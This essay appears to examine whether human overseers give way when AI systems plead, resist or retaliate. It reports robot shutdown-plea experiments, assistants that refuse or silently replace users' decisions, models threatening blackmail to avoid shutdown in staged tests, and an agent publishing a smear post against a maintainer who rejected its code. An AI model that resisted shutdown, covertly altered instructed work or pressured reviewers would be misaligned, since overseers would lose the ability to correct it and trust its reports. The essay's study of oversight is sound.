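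A deal like this would help overseers learn about faults they had missed. The main obstacle is trust, since a model can't easily tell a genuine offer from another test when developers control what it sees and often test it in invented situations. Negotiating is also riskier for the model because, by default, it forgets the conversation, while people can remember what it reveals. A later essay, *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, suggests prioritizing deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, since these depend less on long-term promises.

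In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposes three policies that could make offers more believable:

- Companies would not stage fake versions of situations in which they might one day want to make a real deal.
- They would choose a particular piece of text, an "honesty string", and never lie to a model in a conversation that contained it. They would stop outside users from entering it.
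- They would try to compensate a model that harmed its own interests by helping people, especially if somebody had deceived it.

Researchers would have to give up some experiments. Finnveden thinks that part of a well-known study of "sleeper agents", models trained to conceal bad behaviour, would have broken the first rule, because the researchers created something close to a negotiation but did not follow through when the model confessed. His policies would still let researchers test whether models take fake opportunities to seize power, which is one of the main ways companies can catch a dangerous system.

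Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules for a company. Only designated administrators could send a model statements marked as honest. The company would log each use, and a compliance officer would review the log and publish a report every quarter. Employees could report violations without retaliation. The draft is rough and was written in only a few days. But such rules would help protect against appeasement, because an employee could not privately decide what to promise an AI.

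### Interests that might matter

Philosophers call a being a moral patient if things can go well or badly for it in a way that matters morally. Most people would count dogs but not calculators. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) quotes the constitution Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, in which the company says it is "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient". Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, thinks the company is wrong to present this as an open question.

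The moral argument for taking an AI system's reactions into account requires only uncertainty about whether they matter morally. Someone who is unsure whether a box contains a cat should not throw it into a river, even if the box is probably empty. The case for caution is strongest when the precaution requires little sacrifice. It is much weaker when caution would endanger people, for example if a company kept a model running for the model's sake after finding that it gave lethal medical advice.

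Salib and Goldstein think that people who worry about AI welfare should spend less effort arguing about moral status, which may be impossible to settle. They expect contract and property rights to protect an AI's welfare anyway, if it has any. These rights would not help a system that can suffer but is too simple to use them.

Anthropic gives both moral and prudent reasons for its treatment of retired models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and keeping them lets the company run the model again. Anthropic also promised to interview models about their development and use when it retires them, and to record any preferences they express about future models, though it did not promise to act on those preferences.

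The prudent reason comes from tests that placed Claude Opus 4 in fictional scenarios where it faced replacement. It strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, but it sometimes misbehaved when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic hopes that making retirement less final will give models less reason to misbehave. It calls its concern for the models' welfare more speculative.

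In a trial of the interviews, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the process and give more support to users who would miss a retiring model. The company wrote a standard procedure and published guidance for users.

The company went further with Claude Opus 3. It retired the model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In its interview, the model described itself as "at peace" with retirement and expressed interest in sharing its "musings". Anthropic suggested a blog and committed to posting weekly essays from the model for at least three months. Staff would review the essays and could veto them, but would not edit them.

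Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for other models, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. It is also unclear how much Opus 3's preferences influenced the decision. Many users and employees were fond of the model, which the company gave as one reason for choosing it. As with GPT-4o, the decision may partly reflect consideration for the people who like the model rather than for the model itself.

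### The case against concessions

Suleyman (2025) had already criticised this approach in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, before Anthropic announced its commitments. He warns about "seemingly conscious AI", a system that imitates consciousness convincingly but feels nothing. He argues that if such a system says it suffers or has a right to stay switched on, some people will campaign on its behalf, and their claims will be hard to disprove. He calls work on model welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous". He wants developers to build systems that do not claim to have feelings and that occasionally remind users of the systems' limits.

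He also argues in his 2026 essay that Anthropic's reasoning is circular. The company trains Claude on a document that treats Claude's moral status as uncertain. When Claude then expresses the same uncertainty, people may take this as a sign that it has an inner life, although training would have produced the same words whether or not it had one. Retirement interviews have the same weakness. Anthropic accepts that the context of an interview and the model's trust in the company can bias the answers.

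This is a good reason not to treat a model's stated wishes as evidence of what it feels. But by the same reasoning, a model's denial that it has feelings is uninformative if the company trained it to deny them. Fiora Starlight reports that newer Claude models object less to retirement than older ones, and suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. A simpler explanation is that training changed what they say. We can't tell from their answers which explanation is right. Suleyman also argues that consciousness very probably requires a living body. That would be a better reason to dismiss the moral argument, although he acknowledges that the science is unsettled.

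Circularity does not undermine the prudent argument, because that argument is about what a system does. A model that training has made resistant to shutdown can be dangerous even if it feels nothing. Critics can reply that the company should train the resistance away instead of bargaining with the model. Anthropic agrees that training is part of the answer. There would be little need for deals if training always worked, but supporters of deals are planning for a system whose training has failed without anyone noticing.

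Another objection is that concessions may reward complaint. If a company keeps the models that protest and retires the ones that don't, later models may learn from accounts of this that protesting works. Critics could point out that misbehaviour in tests helped persuade Anthropic to make its commitments. However, Anthropic preserves the weights of every released model, including those that never complained, and Opus 3 received its blog after accepting retirement. When a rule applies to every model, each has little to gain from protesting. Making an exception for one model after it protests is riskier, especially if the protest included a threat, since giving in to threats can invite more of them.

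Deals could also encourage false confessions. A model trained on articles about payments to misaligned AI might claim to be misaligned when it has nothing to reveal. Redwood Research therefore suggests paying only if the AI really was scheming and could help, although paying other AIs might sometimes be worthwhile to set a good precedent.

Suleyman's most serious objection is that consideration for an AI system could make it harder to stop. He describes an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents coordinated an attack on the servers of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thinks such agents would be more dangerous if they also believed that people were violating their rights. This is plausible, but by his own account the agents were trying to raise a benchmark score, so they did not need to believe they had rights in order to cause harm. *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude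 Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (EconoTimes, December 2026) reported that he would oppose comparable welfare measures at Microsoft as long as he held his job.

Similar problems might arise when AI systems consider each other's welfare. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested how five models treated other models. Claude Opus 4.8 appeared to show more regard for another model's welfare when that model expressed more distress. The paper warns that such regard could make misaligned agents more likely to cooperate with one another. This matters for oversight because companies now use models to review other models' work.

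Overseers could also find it harder to stop a model after a long conversation with it about its hopes. Experiments have tested whether people hesitate when a machine pleads with them, but there appears to be no study of whether a company's welfare policies make its overseers slower to stop a system, so it is hard to know how large this problem is.

### Telling accommodation from appeasement

A company that wants to consider a system's interests needs a way to do so without excusing timid reviewers. One workable test is to count a decision as accommodation only if it meets three conditions:

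- The people responsible state their reasons openly.
- An institution makes the decision, not a lone reviewer.
- Overseers keep their powers to object to the system's work and to stop it.

Overseers who must state their reasons openly are less likely to make a concession merely because they are afraid of an argument, since that reason is awkward to write down. An institution can treat similar cases alike, and it does not have to decide late in the day while an agent is sending messages. The last condition prevents a concession from weakening the checks that would show whether it was a mistake.

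Interviewing a model before retiring it need not be appeasement. When Anthropic did this with Opus 3, it published its reasons and the limits of its offer, made the decision as a company, and went ahead with the retirement. Nothing in the arrangement stopped employees from criticising Opus 3 or the company from withdrawing it later. An interviewer who was moved by a model's answers and quietly persuaded a colleague to delay its retirement would be appeasing it. So would a company that promised to keep a model running whatever it did. A decision that isn't appeasement can still be unwise. Suleyman, for example, could accept this about the interviews and still believe that they teach models and users the wrong lesson.

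Suppose the reviewer at the online shop comments on the retries, and the agent calls itself worthless and begs her not to mark its work as a failure. She deletes the comment and approves the change. She made the decision alone, nobody else knows why, and the objection has disappeared. She has appeased the agent, even if she acted out of kindness and even if the agent can suffer.

She could have been considerate and still blocked the release. For example, she could have reported the agent's apparent distress to the people responsible for the system, since it may be a fault in the agent or, less likely, a sign that something is going badly for it. In either case, the customers should not suffer because of it.

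The third condition matters most when a company is open about a bad policy. For example, managers might announce that reviewers must leave out criticism whenever a model seems distressed. They would have stated their reasons and decided as an institution, but also removed the power to object. Giving a model an absolute right not to be switched off would fail for a similar reason.

Contract rights for AI systems are harder to judge. If a system could make agreements with anyone willing, its developer would have less control over it, and people's ability to stop it in an emergency would depend on how legislators wrote the law. Paying a misaligned system to reveal its faults is easier to justify, as long as the company keeps monitoring the system after paying it.

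## Do overseers back down when the system itself objects?

Suppose an agent begs a reviewer not to reject its work. She would sometimes give in if people hold back their objections around powerful AI, but would mostly reject the work anyway if people care little about a machine's opinion. The experiments that bear on this have almost never involved people whose job is to oversee AI. Their subjects have mainly been students who could switch off a robot, online workers whose AI assistant was slow to help, and friends or colleagues on a video call with an AI agent.

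Most of these experiments show more clearly what people did than why, so it is hard to tell whether they were appeasing the system, had been honestly persuaded, or had lost interest.

### Robots that asked to stay on

*Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) reports an early experiment in which people played the code-breaking game Mastermind with a cat-shaped robot. The robot gave some players clever suggestions and others poor ones, and was agreeable with some and pushy with others. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Good News*, after about eight minutes a voice on the intercom told each player to switch the robot off and warned that this would erase its memory and personality forever, and the robot started begging not to be switched off. Players hesitated for an average of 34.5 seconds if the robot had been intelligent and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds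 if it had been neither.

People in the experiment found it harder to switch off a clever, pleasant robot than a stupid, unpleasant one. The robot begged in every case, so the experiment can't show whether begging made them hesitate. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* reports that everyone eventually switched the robot off, under pressure from a scientist who was watching. But IEEE Spectrum describes the participants as free to leave it on, so it is unclear how much pressure they felt.

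Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, varied the plea. They had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot called Nao, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept to the task with others. The experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that participants could switch the robot off if they liked.

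After this announcement, the robot cried out to 43 participants, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared. Thirteen of them left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 people who heard no objection.

The researchers asked all 14 people who left the robot on for their reasons, and some gave more than one. Eight felt sorry for it, six did not want to act against its will, and three said they had a free choice. Two were curious whether it would keep interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by its behaviour. Because pity and respect for the robot's wishes were the most common reasons, this is fairly good evidence that a machine's plea can change what people do.

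Doubt about what the experimenter wanted could also have affected people's decisions, although it was not among the listed reasons. When the researchers asked whether the announcement had sounded like a request or a free choice, answers varied widely and averaged near the middle of the scale. Someone who heard a request had more reason to press the button, whatever the robot said.

Among people who switched the robot off, those who heard its plea waited an average of 10 seconds, compared with 4.7 seconds for the others. The delay was longest, at about 14 seconds, when the robot had kept strictly to the task before pleading, and was about 6 seconds when the conversation before the plea had been more sociable. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the sudden show of emotion conflicted with people's impression of the robot as machine-like.

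The robot's earlier manner affected how long people took to switch it off, but had no clear effect on whether they did. A coding agent is more like the task-focused robot, so its first plea might startle a reviewer more than a plea from a chatty companion would. A delay of 14 seconds would make no difference to a code review, but it could matter if the agent was deleting a customer database.

The robot's plea made participants with a strong interest in technology take longer to switch it off, but it had little effect on how quickly those with little interest in technology, or those with very negative attitudes to robots, did so. *It was Tragic* (2025) describes a later study by Őrsi and colleagues in which people with positive attitudes to robots were more likely to comply with a robot's request to stay on. People who choose to work with AI probably tend to like it, so technical staff might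 not ignore such a plea. A writer for IEEE Spectrum thought that most roboticists would have no qualms about switching off the begging robot, but admitted to feeling bad for robots despite knowing that they were only running code.

### An assistant that delays a letter

AI assistants more often resist by questioning an instruction or delaying it than by pleading for their lives. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, tested whether such questioning or delay changes what people do after they have made a decision.

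Yang recruited 360 American adults online and asked them to imagine managing a $10,000 investment in a startup. They worked with an AI assistant on a letter encouraging other people to invest. Sixteen days later in the story, the lead investor withdrew $6,000. Every participant then chose to pull out, signed a statement explaining why, and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. The assistant's replies came from a script that differed between six groups:

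| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation letter | Finally preferred to suspend the investment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter without comment | 88.3% | 43.3% |
| Questioned the decision by citing the participant's main reason for investing (soft resistance) | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Questioned the decision without citing anything specific (neutral challenge) | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Openly opposed going ahead at once (hard resistance) | 59.6% | 59.6% |
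| Asked whether the participant wanted its opinion first (consent) | 60.7% | 57.4% |
| Wrote a letter suspending the investment instead (substitution) | 11.7% | 70.0% |

In the four groups where the assistant paused before writing, between 47% and 61% of people sent the letter. Many people dropped their decision even though they only had to repeat the instruction to get a correct letter.

But they probably weren't trying to avoid the assistant's displeasure. If they had been, open opposition should have stopped more people than a polite offer of advice, but the two had almost the same effect. The simplest explanation is that any interruption gave people a chance to reconsider or lose interest. With about 60 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between forms of resistance, though the harshest form showed no sign of working best.

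The participants' views were also unsettled. Of the 60 people whose assistant complied at once, 43.3% said at the end that they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it, and at least 19 of them must have already sent a cancellation letter. The final answers are therefore a poor guide to what participants wanted when they sent the letter, and we can't use them to identify people who gave way against their own judgement. Also, no real money depended on the choice.

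The result still matters for designing oversight tools. Suppose a company's software lets a reviewer approve an agent's change with one click, but asks "Would you like to hear the agent's reasons?" whenever she tries to reject it. Reviewers would probably abandon some rejections, including correct ones, even if nobody felt intimidated. The company could ask the same question before approvals, or let the reviewer record her rejection before she reads the agent's reasons.

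Real assistants also resist in these ways. In another test, Yang had six AI models help a simulated company founder think through a plan to sell shares to the public. The founder then decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out this decision. Forty-five withheld or refused the email, and 36 replaced the decision with a pause or delay. Long conversations seem to cause much of this resistance. In a separate scenario about rehiring a dismissed employee, all five models Yang tested without an earlier conversation wrote every letter requested. A reviewer who works with the same agent for months might therefore meet more resistance than someone who uses it once, although Yang did not test memory that lasts between conversations.

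Yang also collected 118 public reports of assistants and companion chatbots that used their history with a user or interfered with what the user wanted. One user put off deleting some AI companions after they cried and begged. This looks more like giving in to a plea than anything in the experiment, but the person was an ordinary user who was probably fond of the companions. People also choose which experiences to post, so the reports can't show how often this happens.

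### A changed letter that people sent anyway

In one group in Yang's experiment, the assistant substituted a different letter. Forty-five of that group's 60 participants (75%) sent a letter that kept the investment pending instead of cancelling it, and only seven sent a real cancellation.

This happened mostly because participants didn't notice a problem, not because they appeased the assistant. The assistant voiced no objection for them to give way to. It supplied a letter that looked like the one they had requested, without marking what it had changed. Participants rated it as no more likely to have questioned their decision than the assistant that had simply complied.

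The clearest cases are 11 people who sent the suspension letter and afterwards said they still wanted to cancel. The other 34 said they preferred a suspension. Some may have noticed the change and liked it, and others may have adjusted their view to fit the letter they sent. Yang asked them only after they had sent it, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

The same thing could happen at the online shop. The reviewer tells the agent to stop retrying failed payments. The agent sends back tidy code that still retries them, but in a function with a different name and after a longer delay. She sees that the old function is gone and approves the change. Telling her to be braver would not help, because she believes the agent did what she asked.

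A vague complaint might not help either. When Yang's participants asked for changes to the letter's tone or wording, the assistant polished it and kept the suspension. They got a cancellation only if they said the letter should say they were leaving. Yang recommends that software show people any important difference between what they asked for and what they got, and require them to approve it.

### An AI agent on a video call

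People also have to decide how to treat an AI agent while others are watching. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 18 pairs of people who already knew each other. Each pair discussed plans for an imaginary school on a video call with a voice agent called Lisa. The researchers had secretly instructed the agent to nudge them towards a particular answer.

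In one version of the call, the agent appeared at a virtual table and could speak during pauses. In another, it stayed at the edge of the screen until someone invited it to the table, and either participant could later remove it with a button. In the last, participants consulted it in private rooms.

Participants were quite willing to disagree with the agent. One said, "I don't have to placate her." But some admitted that they had interrupted it less than they wanted to, and had disagreed more politely than they would have in private. One said this was partly because their partner was watching, and explained, "You're afraid of the judgment of other humans."

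Once they had invited the agent, most pairs that could remove it kept it in the discussion until the end, even when visibly frustrated. Some argued with it for several turns before removing it, although they already agreed with each other and didn't need to persuade it. A timid person would be unlikely to start such a long argument. These participants seem to have wanted to win, and they gave the agent their attention for longer than it deserved.

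Others thought removing the agent was not worth the trouble, since they could manage it by talking. Removing it could also lead to questions from their partner, such as "Why'd you kick her out?" Sometimes one person gave in to the other about whether the agent should stay. This better fits the view that overseers defer to the people around an AI system than the view that they fear the system itself.

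The private rooms had a different problem, so it doesn't follow that overseers should work alone. Participants there rarely argued with the agent and left if they disagreed. They were also less critical of it, because it tended to praise their ideas before adding its own. One participant asked about cooking as a way to build friendships between students. The agent praised the idea, then moved on to where ingredients come from, which suited the answer it was meant to promote. When two people heard the agent together, a sceptical one could prompt the other to question it.

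The calls involved no safety decision, and the agent was friendly throughout. One participant said they would probably have interrupted it more if it had behaved like "a troll". People might therefore be more willing to interrupt a hostile agent, unless they had reason to worry about what it might do next.

### Feeling watched

An agent can make people uncomfortable without objecting to anything. In *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a short opinion piece with an AI editor. The most humanlike version of the editor moved its own cursor through the text and typed suggestions one letter at a time. Several writers felt watched or judged. One typed faster because something seemed to be "chasing behind my cursor". Another, whose editor commented as they wrote, became reluctant to put down rough ideas.

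Other writers hardly cared. One stopped noticing the cursor after the initial surprise, and another found the agent easier to ignore than a person because there was "nobody else's emotion to consider". The study did not test whether the writers who felt watched accepted more of the agent's suggestions.

The AI was also checking the person's work, which is the reverse of oversight. But a reviewer might become similarly guarded if an agent replies to her comments while she is still typing them. Companies can avoid this by letting her finish the review before the agent sees it.

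### When an AI teammate makes people quieter

In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (2026), Nia Nixon and colleagues compared 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students. Each team spent 18 minutes in a text chat discussing a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. The AI wrote more than anyone else but contributed the least new information. Students who worked with the AI were less responsive to each other and felt less valued, and the more the AI dominated the chat, the less valued they felt.

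An overseer in such a team might have less chance to raise a problem, or might assume that nobody would listen, but the experiment did not measure whether students withheld objections. *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (Graffius, 2026) points out that the teams with an AI had only two people, while the others had three. People might respond to each other differently in a smaller group even without an AI. The AI was also a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with a fixed personality and a limit of 50 tokens, or a few dozen words, per message. A quieter or more useful agent might not have the same effect.

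*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) reports a similar pattern in teams working on a shared control task. People spoke less often and more briefly when one member was an AI, and the gap was wider on harder tasks. This could be a problem for teams whose members need to warn each other quickly. But people may have had less to say to the AI, so this result alone is weak evidence that they were holding back.

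*Exploring the Antecedents and Consequences of AI-Induced Silence* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) addresses the subject more directly. It defines AI-induced silence as people expressing themselves less once AI-generated material enters a team discussion, and proposes that this silence increases when people fear being judged, when their team already discourages speaking up, and when their own thinking agrees with the AI's. The abstract describes a survey of professionals who have had such discussions but gives no results, so it isn't evidence that AI silences people. The definition is also broader than withholding an objection, because it would include someone who agrees with the AI and has nothing to add.

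### From students and users to trained overseers

Management consultants are closer to professional overseers, because checking advice is part of their work. According to MIT Sloan, researchers followed 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG as they used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, including many in which the consultants asked the model to clarify or justify its suggestions, and classified the persuasive tactics in its replies.

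MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes LLM output that appealed to logic, trust and emotion and included large amounts of analysis the consultants had not requested. It warns that such output could overwhelm people and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

However, a list of tactics doesn't show how often they worked. Stephen Downes notes that the study used a model from 2023, and he doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, it is hard to tell whether a consultant who changed her mind had given in to pressure or learned something useful. A current model may also be more persuasive because it is right more often.

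A duty to act should make overseers harder to sway than the students in Horstmann and colleagues' experiment, who didn't have to switch off the robot and harmed nobody by leaving it on. People have usually acted against a robot when researchers pressed them to. Horstmann and colleagues describe a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in which an experimenter urged participants to give what they believed were electric shocks to a robot. All of them went up to the highest level, although they showed compassion for the robot.

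An overseer's job is less clear-cut than either situation. She has a duty to stop a dangerous system, but she must first decide whether it is dangerous, usually with no one supervising her. If an agent has plainly exposed customers' bank details, a plea is unlikely to stop her from shutting it down. A plea is more likely to work when the evidence is mixed and she is already considering giving the agent another day. She could then give in out of pity while telling herself that she was being careful.

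Experience should also help. Participants in the robot experiments heard the plea only once, from a machine they had just met. Someone who reviews an agent's work every day would soon learn whether its apologies and protests meant anything. The decline in politeness with repeated use also suggests that a plea would lose some of its force. But a reviewer who has worked with the same agent for a year might have become attached to it, and a ten-minute experiment cannot test the effect of that attachment.

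The robot results therefore probably overstate how often a trained reviewer would back down over an obvious fault. They may be a better guide to rare decisions, such as whether to shut down a system for good, because few people make such decisions often enough to get used to them. Yang's results seem more likely to apply to everyday reviews, since a busy professional can also drop an objection when raising it takes an extra step. Both judgements are tentative without a study of real overseers.

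A useful study would have an agent defend a faulty change with the same facts in two tones. One group of professional reviewers would read a neutral explanation, and another would read the same explanation with an aggrieved complaint or a plea added. If the second group approved the change more often while privately still believing it was faulty, the emotion would have caused the extra approvals. Comparing the first group with reviewers who received no explanation would show how many the facts alone had persuaded.

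Researchers would need a different test for systems that can punish the people who overrule them. A reviewer who would ignore an agent's distress might hesitate if the agent could harm her.

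## Does fear of retaliation change what overseers do?

The robots in these experiments could beg but could not hurt anyone who ignored them, whereas an agent that can publish posts and look up people's personal details could. Some employees keep quiet because they fear punishment at work, and overseers might do the same once a system can punish them. No experiment appears to have tested this with professional overseers. The available evidence is one well-documented attack on a volunteer, what other volunteers did afterwards, and surveys of ordinary chatbot users.

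### An agent attacks a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing graphs, and so helps decide which changes go into it. He was only partly an overseer, because he could reject an AI agent's code but could not switch the agent off.

The agent called itself MJ Rathbun. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets an AI model act for days without supervision. The owner describes the agent's personality in a text file. According to NDTV's *AI bot tries to publicly shame developer after its code gets rejected*, the agent submitted a change on 10 February 2026 that seemed to make part of Matplotlib's code about 36% faster.

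Shambaugh closed the request. Matplotlib required every submission of new code to involve a person who understood it, and the maintainers had reserved this task for beginners. He had spent longer describing the task and measuring the likely gain than it would have taken him to write the code.

The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and looked up personal information about him, and it presented some invented details as fact. The post called him insecure and prejudiced and said he was protecting "his little fiefdom". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

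He kept the request closed. In a public reply, he explained the policy and told the agent that its post was wholly inappropriate. He said that such an attack would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would wait to see how an unprecedented situation developed. This was lenient, but he gave his reason openly and still did not accept the code.

On the day the attack appeared, Shambaugh spent hours drafting his own account so that people would not hear only the agent's version, and he published it on 12 February. The agent apologised but went on submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then published an article containing quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. It later withdrew the article and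 apologised.

After further discussion, the maintainers also decided that the speed gain was too fragile and too dependent on the type of machine to be worth having. If Shambaugh had given in, Matplotlib would have ended up with code its maintainers did not want.

Shambaugh wrote in his first post that "the appropriate emotional response is terror", but he seems to have meant terror at what such agents could do to other people. A month later, Weiss interviewed him for *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (2026) and asked how susceptible he was to bullying. Shambaugh said that the attack had not bothered him personally and that he had never been afraid. He was also more excited about volunteering than before.

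The case therefore shows retaliation, but not appeasement. It is a poor test of whether fear deters people from objecting, because Shambaugh had no reason to expect an attack when he closed the request. After the agent published its post, fear could only have affected whether he reopened it. Maintainers who have since read about the case are a better test, because they know an agent might retaliate when they decide whether to close a request.

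Shambaugh was also unusually well prepared. He says he had already tried coding agents, removed his personal information from data brokers and frozen his credit reports. He also knew from the agent's website that it was an agent, not an obsessive person who might come to his house. He believes the same attack would work today against "the right person".

He is probably right. A student who mistook the agent for an angry stranger might accept the code just to end the matter. But people who give in quietly are unlikely to write about it, so we expect to hear mostly from people who stood firm.

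### How much the agent did by itself

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator described the agent as a kind of social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before the agent posted it. Most of their messages to the agent were five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". When the agent reported the bad reaction to its post, they replied, "you should act more professional".

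The operator also shared the agent's personality file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God". The file included the instruction "Don't stand down", but also an instruction not to be an "asshole". The agent could edit the file, so it is unclear who wrote which lines.

Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instructions or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. His best evidence is the agent's activity log, which shows that it worked continuously for 59 hours, with the attack coming about eight hours in. The agent also did its research and wrote two long posts faster than a person could have.

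This is good evidence that no person was posing as an AI, but weaker evidence that nobody suggested the attack, because an operator can send a message at any point in a 59-hour run. Nobody has verified the operator's account, and the operator had a reason to play down their part. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* argues that coverage of the case was too credulous.

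Someone deciding whether to reject an agent's code may not care much who would be behind a reprisal, since she would face the same accusations either way. But who is behind it matters for prevention, because a law against harassment might deter an operator who orders an attack but would probably do less about an operator who isn't paying attention.

The operator of the AI agent MJ Rathbun was the person best placed to stop it, but let it run for six days after the attack. Nothing suggests the operator was afraid of it. Shambaugh guesses they were too interested in the experiment to end it. An aggressive agent can therefore keep running because its operator is curious or careless.

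The agent did not offer to keep quiet in return for anything, so the attack was not blackmail. In staged tests that Anthropic ran in 2025, some models went further and threatened to expose extramarital affairs to avoid a shutdown. The company called those scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely.

### What other maintainers did

The known examples suggest that the attack did not frighten maintainers into relaxing their projects' rules on AI. In June 2026, Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* did not allow agents to submit code or comment on the project at all, and warned that the maintainers might ban people who used AI irresponsibly. This is at least as strict as the policy Shambaugh described in February.

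Amsterdam's *more CoC material to avoid matplotlib-style shenanigans*, an update to a smaller software project's rules, requires that people direct all participation. NumPy's *AI Policy* also forbids agents from submitting code autonomously, though possibly for reasons unrelated to this case.

Individual maintainers may not enforce a rule, even a strict one. A maintainer who is nervous about an agent can leave its request unanswered for months without anyone knowing why.

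Maintainers' public comments are mostly about problems other than retaliation. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), one maintainer said, "We're all just praying that we don't become the next target of this." He seems to have meant the flood of poor submissions, not personal attacks.

*When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) describes a discussion among 15 maintainers of scientific Python and Linux projects, who kept returning to the loss of contact with human contributors. One had redone minor fixes by hand to avoid giving an agent credit for them. Wasser had recently banned an account that was clearly an agent, after it submitted dozens of changes within hours. The maintainers do not sound intimidated, although one who had given in to an agent might not want to say so in front of the others.

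Nobody seems to know how common such attacks are. Matias (2026), a social scientist, was still asking on social media in November whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation.

Many projects on GitHub keep a public record of the changes they accept and refuse. Researchers could use these records to compare how often maintainers refused code from self-declared agents before and after the attack became news. The comparison would be imperfect because the number and quality of submissions changed at the same time. A more direct method would be to ask maintainers in confidence whether they had ever accepted a change, or left one open instead of refusing it, to avoid retaliation.

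### Politeness in case of an uprising

Some chatbot users say they are polite because they worry about what AI might do later. In December 2024 the publisher Future surveyed 510 people in the United States and 518 in the United Kingdom, about half of whom used AI. News reports often give the share who are polite out of fear as 12% in the US and 17% in the UK. The two figures are percentages of different groups, so they don't show that British users are more fearful.

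According to TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, 67% of American users and 71% of British users said they were polite to AI. Of these polite users, 18% in the US and 17% in the UK gave a possible robot uprising as their reason. Multiplying the percentages gives nearly the same result in both countries:

| Share who were polite in case of an uprising | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Of polite AI users | 18% | 17% |
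| Of all AI users | 12% | 12% |
| Of everyone surveyed | 6% | 5% |

GovTech's *How many people are polite to AI*, for example, makes this mistake when it gives 12% as the share of polite American users. The finding also depends on the answers of about 60 people across the two countries. In each country, the shares choosing niceness and fear add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had to choose between them. Some may have picked fear of an uprising as a joke.

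Even if all 60 people were sincere, we could learn little about oversight from their answers. A reviewer could thank an agent as a precaution against an uprising and still reject much of its code. A more informative question would have been whether people had ever avoided complaining to an AI system because they feared the consequences.

People may also be less polite than they say. Most conversations in *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* were blunt, although the two sources define politeness differently.

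Courtesy isn't a reliable sign of submission either. KnowTechie's *Americans rank near the bottom in AI politeness, reports study* covers a 2025 YouGov survey in which 43% of more than 12,000 users in 17 countries regularly said "please" or "thank you" to AI. It also mentions separate research on Americans, which found that people with management responsibilities were the most likely group to use courteous words. Managers are used to giving orders, so their politeness probably has little to do with fear.

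### When approving bad work costs the reviewer less

A reviewer can have a reason to give in even when an attack is very unlikely. Suppose the agent at the online shop can publish posts about people who reject its work. The reviewer is now sure that the retries are faulty, but she thinks there is a 2% chance that the agent will retaliate if she rejects them. If it did, she would spend 100 hours answering accusations and worrying about who had read them. Rejecting the change would therefore take up two hours of her time on average.

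If she approves it, she will later spend an hour helping to repair the code. Other people will spend 50 hours refunding customers and dealing with complaints. The expected costs, in hours, are:

| Decision | Reviewer | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the faulty change | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| Reject it, and the reviewer bears the cost of any reprisal | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Reject it, and the employer bears the cost of any reprisal | 0 | 2 | 2 |

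Approving the change saves the overseer an hour on average, but everyone else loses 50 hours. If she considers only her own time, then with these figures approval is better whenever the chance of a reprisal is above 1%.

If her employer covers all her losses from reprisals, for example by paying for her time and a lawyer, she saves an hour by rejecting the change. Covering more than half is enough to make her better off doing her job properly, because she then loses less than an hour on average by rejecting the change.

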